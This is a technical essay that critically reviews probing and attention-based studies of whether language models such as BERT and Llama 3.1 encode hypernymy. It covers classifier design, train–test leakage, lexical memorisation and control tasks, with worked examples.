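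Regneri and colleagues' description of the attention weights also suggests this. They averaged the weights for each set and drew heat maps with one cell per head. Attention between the nouns seemed lower overall for true pairs than for either comparison set, which suggested to them that high attention marks "some form of surprise for unexpected semantic constructions". If they are right, the critic has a good case, because a measure of surprise at an unexpected word is very close to a measure of absurdity.

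This reading may be wrong, since the only evidence for it is a visual impression of three heat maps, with no numerical values or significance test. The attention weights from "ravens" to all the tokens in a sentence must also add up to one, so if "ravens" attends less to "animals", it must attend more to something else, such as itself or the full stop. The heat maps don't show which. An experimenter could easily test the reading by masking the second noun, recording the probability BERT gives to "animals", "people" and "crows" in that position, and checking whether the less probable nouns receive more attention within each set.

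Regneri and colleagues answer the objection with the last row of the results, which compares unrelated-category pairs with sister pairs. Both produce silly sentences, which the team considers about equally odd. A classifier that could detect only oddity should have been unable to tell the two sets apart, but this one scored 85 per cent. The team infers that the weights reflect more than how reasonable a sentence is, and says the two sets differ only in how abstract the second noun is.

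If the sentences are equally odd, the reply answers the claim that attention weights reflect only absurdity. But a critic could make the weaker claim that the weights differ between true and false pairs because of absurdity, and between the two kinds of false pair because of something else.

The second nouns in the two sets differ in abstractness, as Regneri and colleagues point out, but they are also different words with different frequencies. "Person" probably appears many times in one set, and "crow" can't appear nearly as often in the other. The nouns also differ in how similar they are to the first noun, which is why the experimenters built two comparison sets. Any of these differences could produce the 0.85, and none of them requires the model to represent a taxonomic relation. Success on two sets that both lack the relation can't show what the classifier uses to recognise it.

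The paper is inconsistent about how much it has shown. It claims "clear evidence that LLMs infer linguistic abstraction" in the introduction but describes an initial indicator in the summary, and it says in the discussion of limitations that it does not claim to have found the attention pattern that completely explains taxonomic abstraction. The wording in the summary is closer to what the experiment supports.

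Training a separate classifier on each layer could help. According to Devlin and colleagues, the vectors that enter BERT's first layer contain only the token, its position and a marker for which of two text segments it belongs to. A first-layer head that compares "ravens" with "animals" therefore has no information about what the rest of the sentence means. If the classifier did well on that layer alone, it would have to be using the words and their positions. If accuracy rose only in later layers, after the model had combined the words, that would support both the absurdity explanation and the hypothesis that the model works out the relation in those layers.

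### The same pair in training and test

Regneri and colleagues report accuracy on test sentences, but they don't describe how they divided the sentences into training and test sets. This matters because each pair appears in five sentences. If "Ravens are animals" is in the training set and "That raven is an animal" is in the test set, the classifier is tested on a pair it was trained on.

Suppose they put a random 20 per cent of the sentences in the test set. A test sentence has four siblings, meaning the other sentences made from the same pair. Each sibling has a 0.2 chance of being in the test set too, so the chance that all four are there, leaving none in training, is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016:

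chance of at least one sibling in training = 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984

About 99.8 per cent of the test sentences would therefore have a sibling in the training set. Even if half the sentences went into the test set, the figure would be 94 per cent. It would be lower for pairs with sentences excluded because of the tokeniser. If only a pair's two singular sentences remain, each has one sibling, and the chance that the sibling is in the training set is 80 per cent.

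The experimenters may have kept each pair's sentences on the same side of the split without reporting it. Even a random split may not have inflated the results much. The three sets contained 2,055 pairs in total, and a logistic regression with 144 inputs has far too few coefficients to memorise that many individually. The attention weights also vary with the sentence frame, so sentences built from the same pair do not give identical inputs.

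Lexical memorisation is a greater danger. If the weights for "animals" and "people" differ consistently, a few coefficients would be enough to exploit the difference across hundreds of pairs, and keeping siblings together would not prevent this.

Using five sentences per pair also makes the accuracies look more precise than they are. With a 20 per cent test set and no discarded sentences, the comparison of true and unrelated-category pairs would have 1,370 test sentences. If these were independent, the standard error of the 0.88 would be just under 0.01, but they come from a much smaller number of pairs. In the worst case, where the classifier gets all the sentences about a pair right or all of them wrong, the 1,370 sentences are equivalent to only about 274 observations, and the standard error is 0.02. Chance could then easily produce the gap between 0.88 and 0.84, so it would be unwise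 to draw conclusions from the ranking of the three pairwise results, although all three would still be far above 0.5.

### Attention as an explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much attention weights can explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights do explain it, the words with high weights should be the ones that other methods identify as important, and moving the weights to other words should change the output.

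They tested this mainly on recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads a text word by word. Their networks read the text in both directions, then used a single attention layer to weight the words before making a decision. Neither expectation held consistently. For the text classification tasks, they compared how attention ranked the words with how gradients ranked them. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each word. The average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement.

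Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. One of their models had classified a film review as negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". They constructed a different set of weights, mostly on the word "was", and the output stayed at 0.01, which is almost certainly negative. Shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. Among the exceptions was a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling its weights for patients with diabetes changed the output a lot, probably because a few words in the notes were enough to identify the disease.

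Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but not the argument from altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with components that were trained together with the rest of the model, so weights that an experimenter makes up for one review aren't weights the model would have produced. They also pointed out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

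Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the models needed attention at all. On one news classification task, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the weights could hardly have mattered there. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also tested different weights in a much simpler model that looked at each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to imitate the original's outputs with different attention. The learned weights evidently contained useful information about which words matter. But they did succeed in training models to imitate the original in this way, and they warn researchers against treating attention as the only faithful account of how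 a model reached its decision.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes that the debate mostly concerns simple recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism, whereas models like BERT have many, so some of it may not apply to BERT. Regneri and colleagues also asked only whether the weights differ between kinds of noun pair, not whether they explain an output. Weights can differ systematically even if changing them would have no effect. The dispute becomes relevant when they describe their result as detecting hypernymy "in the abstraction mechanism", which implies that attention does the abstracting.

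One of Jain and Wallace's explanations for their results does apply to BERT. When they used a simple model that didn't mix information between words, attention agreed with gradients much better, at 0.65 to 0.81 on the same classification tasks. They suspect that in the recurrent networks, the vector at each position contained information from the whole text, so the weight on a position didn't reflect only the word there. BERT mixes information between words at every layer. By the tenth layer, a high weight from "ravens" to "animals" may reflect information from other words in the sentence that the vector at "animals" now contains.

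Some heads may have little to do with the meaning of the nouns. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites earlier research on BERT in which some heads attended to fixed positions relative to the current word or to particular grammatical relations. The paper also notes that researchers still dispute how useful attention weights are as explanations.

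#### Evidence from newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives some support to both sides. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that, like Regneri and colleagues' classifier, gives each head its own coefficient. The method learns these coefficients by removing random parts of the input and measuring the effect on the model's output. It then estimates the influence of new inputs about as reliably as methods that repeat the removals each time. Averaging the weights over all heads and layers could be quite inaccurate. This suggests that keeping 144 separate numbers was sensible, and that the overall level of attention in a heat map deserves less trust than the classifier. But Regneri and colleagues fitted their coefficients to labels from feature norms and WordNet rather than to measured effects on the output, so their coefficients, unlike those of the 2025 method,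 can't support a claim about what influences the model.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses a similar method to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to part of an image. It makes the prediction from 1,152 numbers, one for each of 36 heads in each of 32 layers. Each number averages attention over all the tokens in a stretch of text and all those in an image region. Averaging over the pieces of a noun in the same way would have let Regneri and colleagues keep the nouns that BERT's tokeniser split.

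Other results are less encouraging. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases in which a model is told not to use a word and sometimes uses it anyway. When the model was most likely to use the word, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal, which indicates where a model can take information from but not what it does with it. However, these figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a few heads that behaved differently.

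Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. In the strongest version, this raised the attention weights on those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent at a distance of five tokens. The change had no effect on the behaviour of GPT-2 or the smallest Llama 3.2 model, possibly harmed a larger Llama model, and had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. They conclude that these tokens contribute through the computation in their hidden states and not through the attention they receive.

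That conclusion is strong for such a blunt intervention. The experiment pushed every head in every layer in the same direction, which could have disrupted useful heads while helping others, and it used only two random seeds for each Llama model. It does show that a measured change in attention doesn't always change behaviour in the way a researcher expects.

#### Why the weights are not hidden states

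An attention weight is easy to confuse with the information it helps to move. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) sets out the standard calculation. Each head transforms a token's vector from the previous layer into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find the weight from "ravens" to "animals", the head multiplies the query of "ravens" by the key of "animals", number by number, and adds up the products. It then scales the total and compares it with the totals for all the other tokens:

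weight from i to j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ · kₜ / √d)

Here q is a query, k is a key, d is the length of these vectors, and the sum runs over every token t that the head can attend to. The formula doesn't include the value vectors, which hold the information the head moves, so two heads could have identical attention weights and still pass on different information about ravens.

An attention weight also doesn't show why the query and key matched. A head might match "ravens" with "animals" because of their meaning, or because both are plural. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that breaks attention patterns down into interactions between features, which are roughly the recognisable properties that a model's vectors encode. Applying this method to the heads that separate raven–animal from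 raven–person could help show whether they respond to categories or to something more trivial.

The attention weights are also a very small sample of what the model computes. Regneri and colleagues used 144 of them, while BERT-base's hidden states for the two nouns contain 18,432 numbers (768 per noun in each of twelve layers). If their classifier had failed, that would have been weak evidence that BERT lacks the relation, because the information could have been in the hidden states without affecting these weights.

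Its success implies that the previous layer's hidden states, taken together, already contain the information it uses, because a head computes its attention weights from those vectors. A simple probe may still be unable to detect that information in the hidden states. An attention weight depends on the product of two tokens' vectors, and a linear probe that receives the two vectors side by side can only add up their numbers, not multiply one vector by the other.

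## Training a probe on hidden states

Before training a probe, the experimenter has to decide which tokens and layer to take hidden states from, and how to combine two nouns into one input. Each choice affects which patterns the probe can detect and how easily it can detect them.

### Which token's state to take

If the tokeniser splits a noun into pieces, the probe's input is usually either the hidden state at the last piece or the average of the states at all the pieces. The pieces often mean nothing by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

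The same paper found that, in the early layers, the state at the last token of such a word loses information about the individual tokens, which suggests that the model has begun to represent the word as a unit. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) also found that the representation of a split word emerges at its last token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces the process to Layer 1 of Llama2-7B, where attention carries information from the earlier tokens to the last one, and the feed-forward component combines it with the last token's own vector.

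This is another reason to use the last piece in a left-to-right model. Cao and colleagues average the pieces anyway. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* uses the last token for the narrower concept and an average for the broader one.

The two nouns can come from the same sentence or from different ones. Cao and colleagues took them from different sentences and discarded pairs that occurred together, because co-occurrence might give the probe a shortcut. Neither hidden state can then reflect the other noun, so the probe has to infer the relation from two separate representations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hypernymy score depended mostly on the nouns themselves. Replacing each noun's state with the state at the preceding token lowered the score by 0.17 on average, while distorting the model's attention to the context lowered it by 0.06. In ModernBERT, a masked model,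 the context mattered slightly more than the noun, with drops of 0.15 for the context and 0.11 for the noun.

When both nouns are in one sentence, the model can relate them as it processes the text, and the hidden state at the second noun may contain the result. A model could therefore fail the test when the nouns are in separate sentences but still relate them when they appear together.

A third method is to average the states of all the tokens in the sentence. This avoids the problem of split nouns, but it dilutes the signal, since four of the six words in "The word raven relates to animal" are not part of the pair. The vectors that enter the first layer also have the same average for this sentence and for "The word animal relates to raven", because both contain the same words. Any difference between the averages in later layers must come from how the model processed word order.

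### Which layer and component

Each layer produces three sets of numbers: the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the full-block output, which is the hidden state that the next layer receives.

Early layers may not yet have combined a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word. The last layer of a left-to-right model is used to predict the next token, which may displace information about the current one. Cao and colleagues still used the final layer in their main experiment, then repeated it with averages over four groups of layers.

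Many experimenters train a separate probe on every layer and report the best score. In a model with 32 layers, that score will be somewhat too high even if every layer is equally informative, because some probe will do better on the test pairs by chance. Experimenters can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on a separate set of pairs and then running only that layer's probe on the test pairs.

### Combining two nouns

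The simplest way to combine two vectors is concatenation, which places them side by side as one long list. A linear probe then gives each number its own weight. As Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, point out, the score splits into two parts:

score(w, v) = a · e_w + b · e_v

Here e_w and e_v are the vectors of the first and second noun, a and b are learned weight vectors, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The probe can learn that "raven" looks like a member and "bird" looks like a category. It can also score bird–raven differently from raven–bird, because a and b can differ. But no term in the formula involves both nouns, so the probe can't detect whether they belong together.

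The shared-category sets, such as raven–bird, salmon–fish, raven–fish and salmon–bird, expose this weakness. For any choice of weights,

score(raven, bird) + score(salmon, fish) = score(raven, fish) + score(salmon, bird)

because both sides add up the same four terms. A linear probe on concatenated vectors therefore can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it, however many dimensions the vectors have. A nonlinear probe doesn't have to obey this equation.

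Another option is to subtract one vector from the other, which gives e_v − e_w. Swapping the nouns reverses the sign of every number in the difference, so the difference can show which noun is the category, provided that the vectors change in a similar way from member to category across many pairs. The equation above still applies, because a linear probe on differences is a special case of one on concatenated vectors. However, subtraction discards information. Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms*, note that it can't distinguish a feature that both nouns have to the same degree from one that neither has.

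Multiplying the vectors number by number keeps what the nouns have in common, but the product is the same in either order. Cosine similarity has the same limitation. It adds up those products and divides by the lengths of the vectors:

cosine(w, v) = (e_w · e_v) / (|e_w| |e_v|)

Raven–bird and bird–raven have the same cosine, so no threshold can separate them. Cosine can be uninformative even when direction doesn't matter. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, the average similarities in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 were nearly identical for synonyms, antonyms and random words, although a probe could easily identify the antonyms.

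Weeds and colleagues compared several of these methods on 2,564 noun pairs from WordNet. Their vectors recorded the contexts in which each noun occurs in Wikipedia, so the results may not carry over to language models. Half the pairs were taxonomic, and the rest were reversed pairs and sister pairs. Differences scored 0.75 and concatenation 0.74, where guessing would score 0.50. Products scored 0.45 and sums 0.37, which is unsurprising because neither depends on the order of the nouns. On the task of separating sister pairs from taxonomic pairs in either order, sums did best, at 0.68, and differences scored 0.37.

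A probe can take several of these quantities at once. *Hierarchical Embeddings for Hypernymy Detection and Directionality* (2017) combines the difference between the two vectors, their cosine and their lengths, so its classifier receives information about both direction and relatedness.

#### The bilinear score

Cao and colleagues use a bilinear score, which captures both in a single formula:

score(w, v) = e_wᵀ W e_v = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ wᵢ vⱼ

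The probe multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, weights each product by an entry in a learned table, W, and adds the results to get a score. The weight for the third number of "raven" and the seventh of "bird" can differ from the weight for the seventh of "raven" and the third of "bird", so swapping the nouns can change the score. If W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is the dot product, which equals the cosine for vectors of length one. The score is then the same in either order, so it can't show which noun is the broader category.

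Geometrically, Wᵀe_w is a direction in the model's space for a given first noun, and the score measures how far the second noun lies along it. If the relation has a consistent geometry, the categories that include ravens should lie further along the direction for "raven" than other words do. Cao and colleagues train a separate W for each relation and choose the relation with the highest score.

Suppose each noun had a two-number vector: raven (1, 0), bird (2, 1), salmon (0, 1) and fish (−1, 2). Let the rows of W be (3, 1) and (−1, 3). For "raven", Wᵀe_w is 1 × (3, 1) + 0 × (−1, 3) = (3, 1), so raven–bird scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. For "bird", Wᵀe_w is 2 × (3, 1) + 1 × (−1, 3) = (5, 5), so bird–raven scores 5 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 5. The difference probe in the table uses only the second number of the difference, which is 1 − 0 = 1 for raven–bird.

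| Pair | Cosine | Difference probe | Bilinear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| raven–bird (true) | 0.89 | 1 | 7 |
| salmon–fish (true) | 0.89 | 1 | 7 |
| bird–raven (reversed) | 0.89 | −1 | 5 |
| raven–fish (false) | −0.45 | 2 | −1 |
| salmon–bird (false) | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

Cosine similarity separates the false pairs from the true ones but can't detect the reversal. The difference probe detects the reversal but scores raven–fish higher than raven–bird. With a threshold of 6, the bilinear score accepts the two true pairs and rejects the other three.

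For Llama 3.1 8B, each W contains about 16.8 million weights, compared with 8,192 for a linear probe on concatenated vectors, so a bilinear probe can more easily fit accidental patterns in its training pairs. It can also score a pair without comparing the nouns. If all the vectors share a component, W can multiply that component of one noun by the features of the other, which amounts to scoring a single word.

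The bilinear probe was only moderately successful. Cao and colleagues tested it on nouns alone, with a word-disjoint split and seven possible labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 score was 0.49 for hypernymy and 0.46 for hyponymy, before they subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors.

### A probing experiment on three models

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* put both nouns into one sentence so that the models could combine them. It averaged the hidden states over all the sentence's tokens and trained a linear probe on the result. With this design, a linear probe can detect an interaction between the two nouns if the model has already computed it.

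The dataset contains 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations (hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy and antonymy), plus 1,000 random pairs. The hypernymy and hyponymy sets contain different pairs and have opposite word orders. Each pair appears in three sentences: "The word A relates to B", "A and B are connected" and "Consider A and B together". The training set has 80 per cent of the pairs and the test set has the other 20 per cent, with no words shared between the two sets.

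These frames largely avoid the absurdity problem, but they are not perfectly neutral. "A and B are connected" is less true of a random pair than of the others, which could help the probe identify the random pairs but wouldn't obviously help it distinguish hypernymy from hyponymy.

The models were Pythia-70M (6 layers and 70 million parameters), GPT-2 (12 layers and 124 million) and Llama 3.1 8B. The probe chose among five labels, so guessing would score 0.20. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

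| Pairs | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Random | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Accuracy rises with model size for every kind of pair. The reported margin of error for hypernymy in Llama is 0.03, but the true margin could be as large as 0.06, because the test sentences come from only about 200 pairs.

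#### Where the signal is

The experimenters conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers. They base this partly on the "centre of mass", which is the average layer number weighted by accuracy, scaled so that the first layer is 0 and the last is 1. It was close to 0.5 for every relation in every model.

That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a completely flat profile would also have a centre of mass of 0.5. If Llama's accuracy rose steadily from 0.60 at the first layer to 0.75 at the last, the centre of mass would still be only 0.52. The actual profile was fairly flat. Probe accuracy for hypernymy in Llama averaged 0.66 across all layers, against 0.75 at the best one, and the position of the best layer was uncertain for most relations. It is safer to conclude that a probe can find the signal at many depths, which is consistent with the experimenters' description of it as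 diffuse.

The full-block output generally gave the best results. In Llama, the feed-forward output did slightly worse and the attention output a little worse than that, while in the smaller models the feed-forward and attention outputs did about equally well. The exception was hyponymy in Pythia and GPT-2, where the attention output did better than the full-block output.

We should expect the full-block output to do well, since it includes what all the earlier layers added. The feed-forward output has a small lead in Llama, but it might only be passing on information that attention had already combined, in a form that suits a linear probe. The lead therefore doesn't show that the feed-forward component computes the relation.

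### Reversing the word order

To test directionality, the experimenters reversed the words in the test sentences and swapped the hypernymy and hyponymy labels. Random pairs kept their label. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after the reversal.

| Pairs | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.65 |
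| Random | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

The scores before reversal are higher than in the main experiment, probably because this test involved only three kinds of pair.

Even the weakest Llama result is good evidence that the averaged states reflect word order. A probe that ignored order would give a reversed sentence the same label as the original, so it would mislabel the reverse of every pair it had labelled correctly. If it scored 0.89 on the hyponymy pairs, it could score at most 0.11 on the same pairs reversed, but the actual score was 0.65.

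The drop from 0.89 to 0.65 also shows that the probe handles one order better than the other. The experimenters attribute this to a bias in how models encode hierarchies, but the pairs themselves could also cause it. The hypernymy and hyponymy sets contain different words, and reversing the pairs puts words in positions where they may rarely appear in the training set.

It is also unclear which order is weaker. The description of the data gives dog–animal as an example of hypernymy, but the description of this test gives "The word animal relates to dog". This doesn't affect the size of the drop, but readers would have to check the data to know whether Llama handles category-first sentences worse than member-first ones.

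These results look much better than the directionality scores that Cao and colleagues report. If one probe had produced both of Llama's hyponymy scores, it would have been right in both orders for at least 54 per cent of the pairs (0.89 + 0.65 − 1). The best layer often differed between the two orders, so the figure for any single layer could be lower. Cao and colleagues, who required both answers to be right, found 0.25 for Llama before subtracting the random probe's score. Their test was harder, partly because it used more labels and took the two nouns from separate sentences. The gap could arise because Llama computes much of the directional information only when it processes the two nouns together, but confirming this would require an experiment that varies only whether the nouns are processed together.

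### New sentence frames

The experimenters also tested Llama's probes on the sentence "A occurs with B" and the bare pair "A B", two formats that were absent from training. The results below are averaged over the relations.

| Format | Mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| "A occurs with B" | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| "A B" | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The experimenters argue that the signal is mostly independent of the wording, and that the new formats only disrupt the probe's calibration. The 0.92 shows that at least one layer's probe transferred very well. But the mean was 0.47, so many other layers must have done badly, and the experimenters chose the best layer by its results on the new sentences. A layer chosen in advance could have scored much lower.

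Averaging the hidden states over the whole sentence may explain part of the loss. Replacing "relates to" with "occurs with" changes the average even if the states at the two nouns stay much the same. Training the probe on the second noun's last token would show how much of the loss comes from the frame's words.

### What else the probe could be detecting

The dataset follows the proportions in WordNet, so 66 per cent of the pairs are nouns, 23 per cent are verbs and 11 per cent are adjectives. WordNet also arranges verbs in a hierarchy, but the relation is closer to "is a way of", as walking is a way of moving. It doesn't arrange adjectives by hypernymy, so the adjective pairs must belong to the other sets, and a probe that detects adjectives can rule out two of the five labels.

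If the hypernymy pairs keep the overall ratio of nouns to verbs, about a quarter of them are verbs. Llama's score of 0.75 could then average 0.80 on nouns and 0.61 on verbs, or 0.73 on nouns and 0.81 on verbs. Reporting the nouns separately would settle this without a new experiment.

A more serious possibility is that the probe detects how general each word is, which was also a possibility with BERT's attention weights. It could label a specific word followed by a general one as one relation and the opposite order as the other. This probe would also pass the word-order test, because reversing the words reverses their order of generality.

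Generality alone can't explain the probe's accuracy, since some random pairs must also combine a specific word with a general one, and the probe labelled 93 per cent of random pairs correctly in Llama. But generality and relatedness together could explain it, and the dataset has no sister pairs or pairs such as whale–fish to rule this out. The paper's interventions on sparse features have the same problem, because their effects are measured with the same kind of probe.

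The word-disjoint split doesn't solve this problem either. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that classifiers can learn which regions of the vector space contain typical category words. If "device" is in the training set and "appliance" is in the test set, the classifier can recognise "appliance" by its similarity to "device". Roller and Erk found that a classifier trained on concatenated vectors had largely learned to detect words that occur in contexts like "animals such as cats". Those vectors came from counts of grammatical contexts, but language models learn from the same kinds of sentence.

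To measure how much this matters, the experimenter can train a second probe on one noun alone and compare its score with that of the full probe. Weeds and colleagues did this with the second noun and scored 0.69, against 0.75 for differences, so most of the improvement over guessing didn't require the first noun. On another dataset, the second noun alone scored 0.75, slightly better than any method that used both. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) found much the same under a word-disjoint split in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* On four of their five datasets, the second noun alone came within 0.05 of the best method, and on one of those the scores were equal.

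The baseline needs a state for each noun that doesn't reflect the other. In Llama, the state at the first noun already qualifies, because it can't depend on the second. To get one for the second noun, the experimenter can use the same sentence with the first noun replaced by a fixed word such as "thing". A linear probe on these two states, concatenated, would have information about each noun and its position but none about the relation between them. If it scored close to 0.75 on the hypernymy pairs, the published result would not be evidence that Llama represents the relation. If it scored much lower, the difference between the two scores would be a better measure of what the model computes from the pair than the 0.75 itself.

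## Ruling out memorised words and probes that learn by themselves

A probe that ignores the first noun may have learned what category words have in common, or it may only have memorised that pairs ending in "animal" were labelled true in training. Levy and colleagues called the second, cruder shortcut lexical memorisation. It is easier to prevent than the first, but preventing it doesn't guarantee that the probe's remaining accuracy reflects knowledge of the relation.

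### A classifier that ignores the first noun

Suppose an experimenter has 100 true pairs and 100 false ones, which end in the following nouns.

| Second noun | True pairs | False pairs |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 40 | 0 |
| tool | 30 | 2 |
| vegetable | 30 | 0 |
| person | 0 | 40 |
| container | 0 | 30 |
| flower | 0 | 28 |

A classifier can get 198 of the 200 pairs right (99 per cent) by accepting every pair that ends in "animal", "tool" or "vegetable" and rejecting the rest. It would accept teapot–animal as well as raven–animal. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't reveal this problem, because those pairs end in the same six nouns.

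Now suppose the experimenter replaces the false pairs with new ones made by reassigning the category nouns. Twenty tools and twenty vegetables get "animal", twenty animals and ten vegetables get "tool", and twenty animals and ten tools get "vegetable". "Animal" then ends 40 true pairs and 40 false ones, so a classifier that always accepts it is right 40 times and wrong 40 times. The other two nouns are also split evenly between true and false pairs, so any rule based on the second noun alone scores exactly 50 per cent. A rule based on the first noun alone does no better, since each first noun occurs once in a true pair and once in a false pair.

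The other remedy is a word-disjoint split, which costs a lot of data. Suppose the experimenter divides the nouns at random into four groups and holds out one for testing. A pair is usable for training only if both its nouns are in the other three groups, and for testing only if both are in the held-out group:

usable for training = 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.56

usable for testing = 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.06

The remaining 38 per cent of the pairs have one noun on each side of the split, and the experimenter has to discard them. Splitting causes the most trouble for lists with few categories. A quarter of O'Connor's 20 category nouns is only five, so the result will depend heavily on which five they are. The experimenter should therefore repeat the split several times with different groups.

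### When the category is new to the probe

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, show why both remedies are worth using. They paired nouns that have a single sense in WordNet with nine categories: bird, insect, fish, tree, flower, vegetable, vehicle, tool and building. Each false pair used a category from the same broad group as the true one, so "skyscraper" could be paired with "vehicle" but not with "insect".

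BERT read the two nouns in separate Wikipedia sentences. The probe received the two resulting vectors, their difference and their element-wise product, and it had a hidden layer of 300 units, so it could compare the nouns. One condition used pairs in which only the hypernym had occurred in training, and the other used pairs in which both nouns were new. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

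| Input to the probe | Hypernyms seen in training | Both nouns new |
|---|---|---|
| Static vectors, hypernym only | 56.32 | 56.09 |
| Static vectors, both nouns | 62.46 | 58.15 |
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.36 | 47.48 |
| BERT, both nouns | 92.81 | 58.48 |

Static vectors give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The figures for them are the best results from three older systems, word2vec, GloVe and FastText. (In Cao and colleagues' summary of this experiment, the probe that scored above 0.90 had seen the hyponyms and not the hypernyms, which is the wrong way round.)

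With BERT's vectors, the hypernym alone was no better than guessing, so the score of 92.81 can't come from the trick in the toy example. Yet the score fell by 34 points when the hypernyms were new. Most likely, the probe had learned a separate rule for each category. It could accept "bird" whenever the first noun resembled those paired with "bird" in training, such as "robin" and "sparrow", and likewise for "tool" and the others. Such rules use both nouns and show that BERT's vectors for birds have something in common, but not that "bird" is related to "robin" in the same way as "tool" is to "hammer".

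This explanation leaves unclear why the probe on static vectors reached only 62.46, since static vectors for birds presumably resemble each other too. BERT's advantage may come from the Wikipedia sentences. A sentence about robins often mentions nests or feathers, or the word "bird" itself, and BERT's hidden state at "robin" can reflect those words. A probe could learn such cues for each of nine categories, but they wouldn't help it with a new category. An easy check would be to remove sentences that contain the hypernym.

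Ravichander and colleagues conclude that their probe found no systematic pattern for hypernymy in BERT. The score of 58.48 per cent is somewhat above chance. The standard error would be about 2 points if the 563 pairs in the three test sets were independent, but they share nine hypernyms, so they are far from independent. False pairs that the probes accepted made up 79.4 per cent of all errors. We would expect this if the probes responded partly to similarity, since a robin has a good deal in common with fish and insects.

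The design also made it hard for the probe to learn a general pattern. There were nine categories and some were held out for testing, so the probe trained on at most eight, and probably about six. The false category also had to be new and from the same broad group, so the experimenters may have trained the probe on plants and objects and tested it on animals. The low score is therefore good evidence that the 92.81 doesn't reflect general knowledge of hypernymy, but much weaker evidence that BERT has no such knowledge.

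### Testing the probe on meaningless labels

A large probe can do well on a task by memorising the answers. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a control task as well as a real one. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence as one of 45 types, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever that word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word.

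They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The hidden states came from ELMo, a recurrent language model released in 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

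The linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and the large probe scored 97.3. But the large probe also memorised most of the random tags in the control task, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered the score on the real task. Dropout, a popular method that disables random parts of a probe during training, didn't help these probes.

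Hewitt and Liang also tested a bilinear probe, the type that Cao and colleagues use. The task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The probe scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, so bilinear probes can memorise a great deal too, although the probe with a hidden layer scored higher on the control (93.0) than on the real task (92.3).

Control tasks have a limitation that matters for noun pairs. A probe can't have memorised the random tag of a word it has never met, so its best possible score depends on the share s of test words that also occurred in training:

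best control score = s + (1 − s) × chance

Under a word-disjoint split, s is zero and the control score can't rise above chance, however large the probe is. Selectivity then measures only how far the real score exceeds chance. Experimenters also have to run the control task on an ordinary random split if they want to know how much their probe can memorise.

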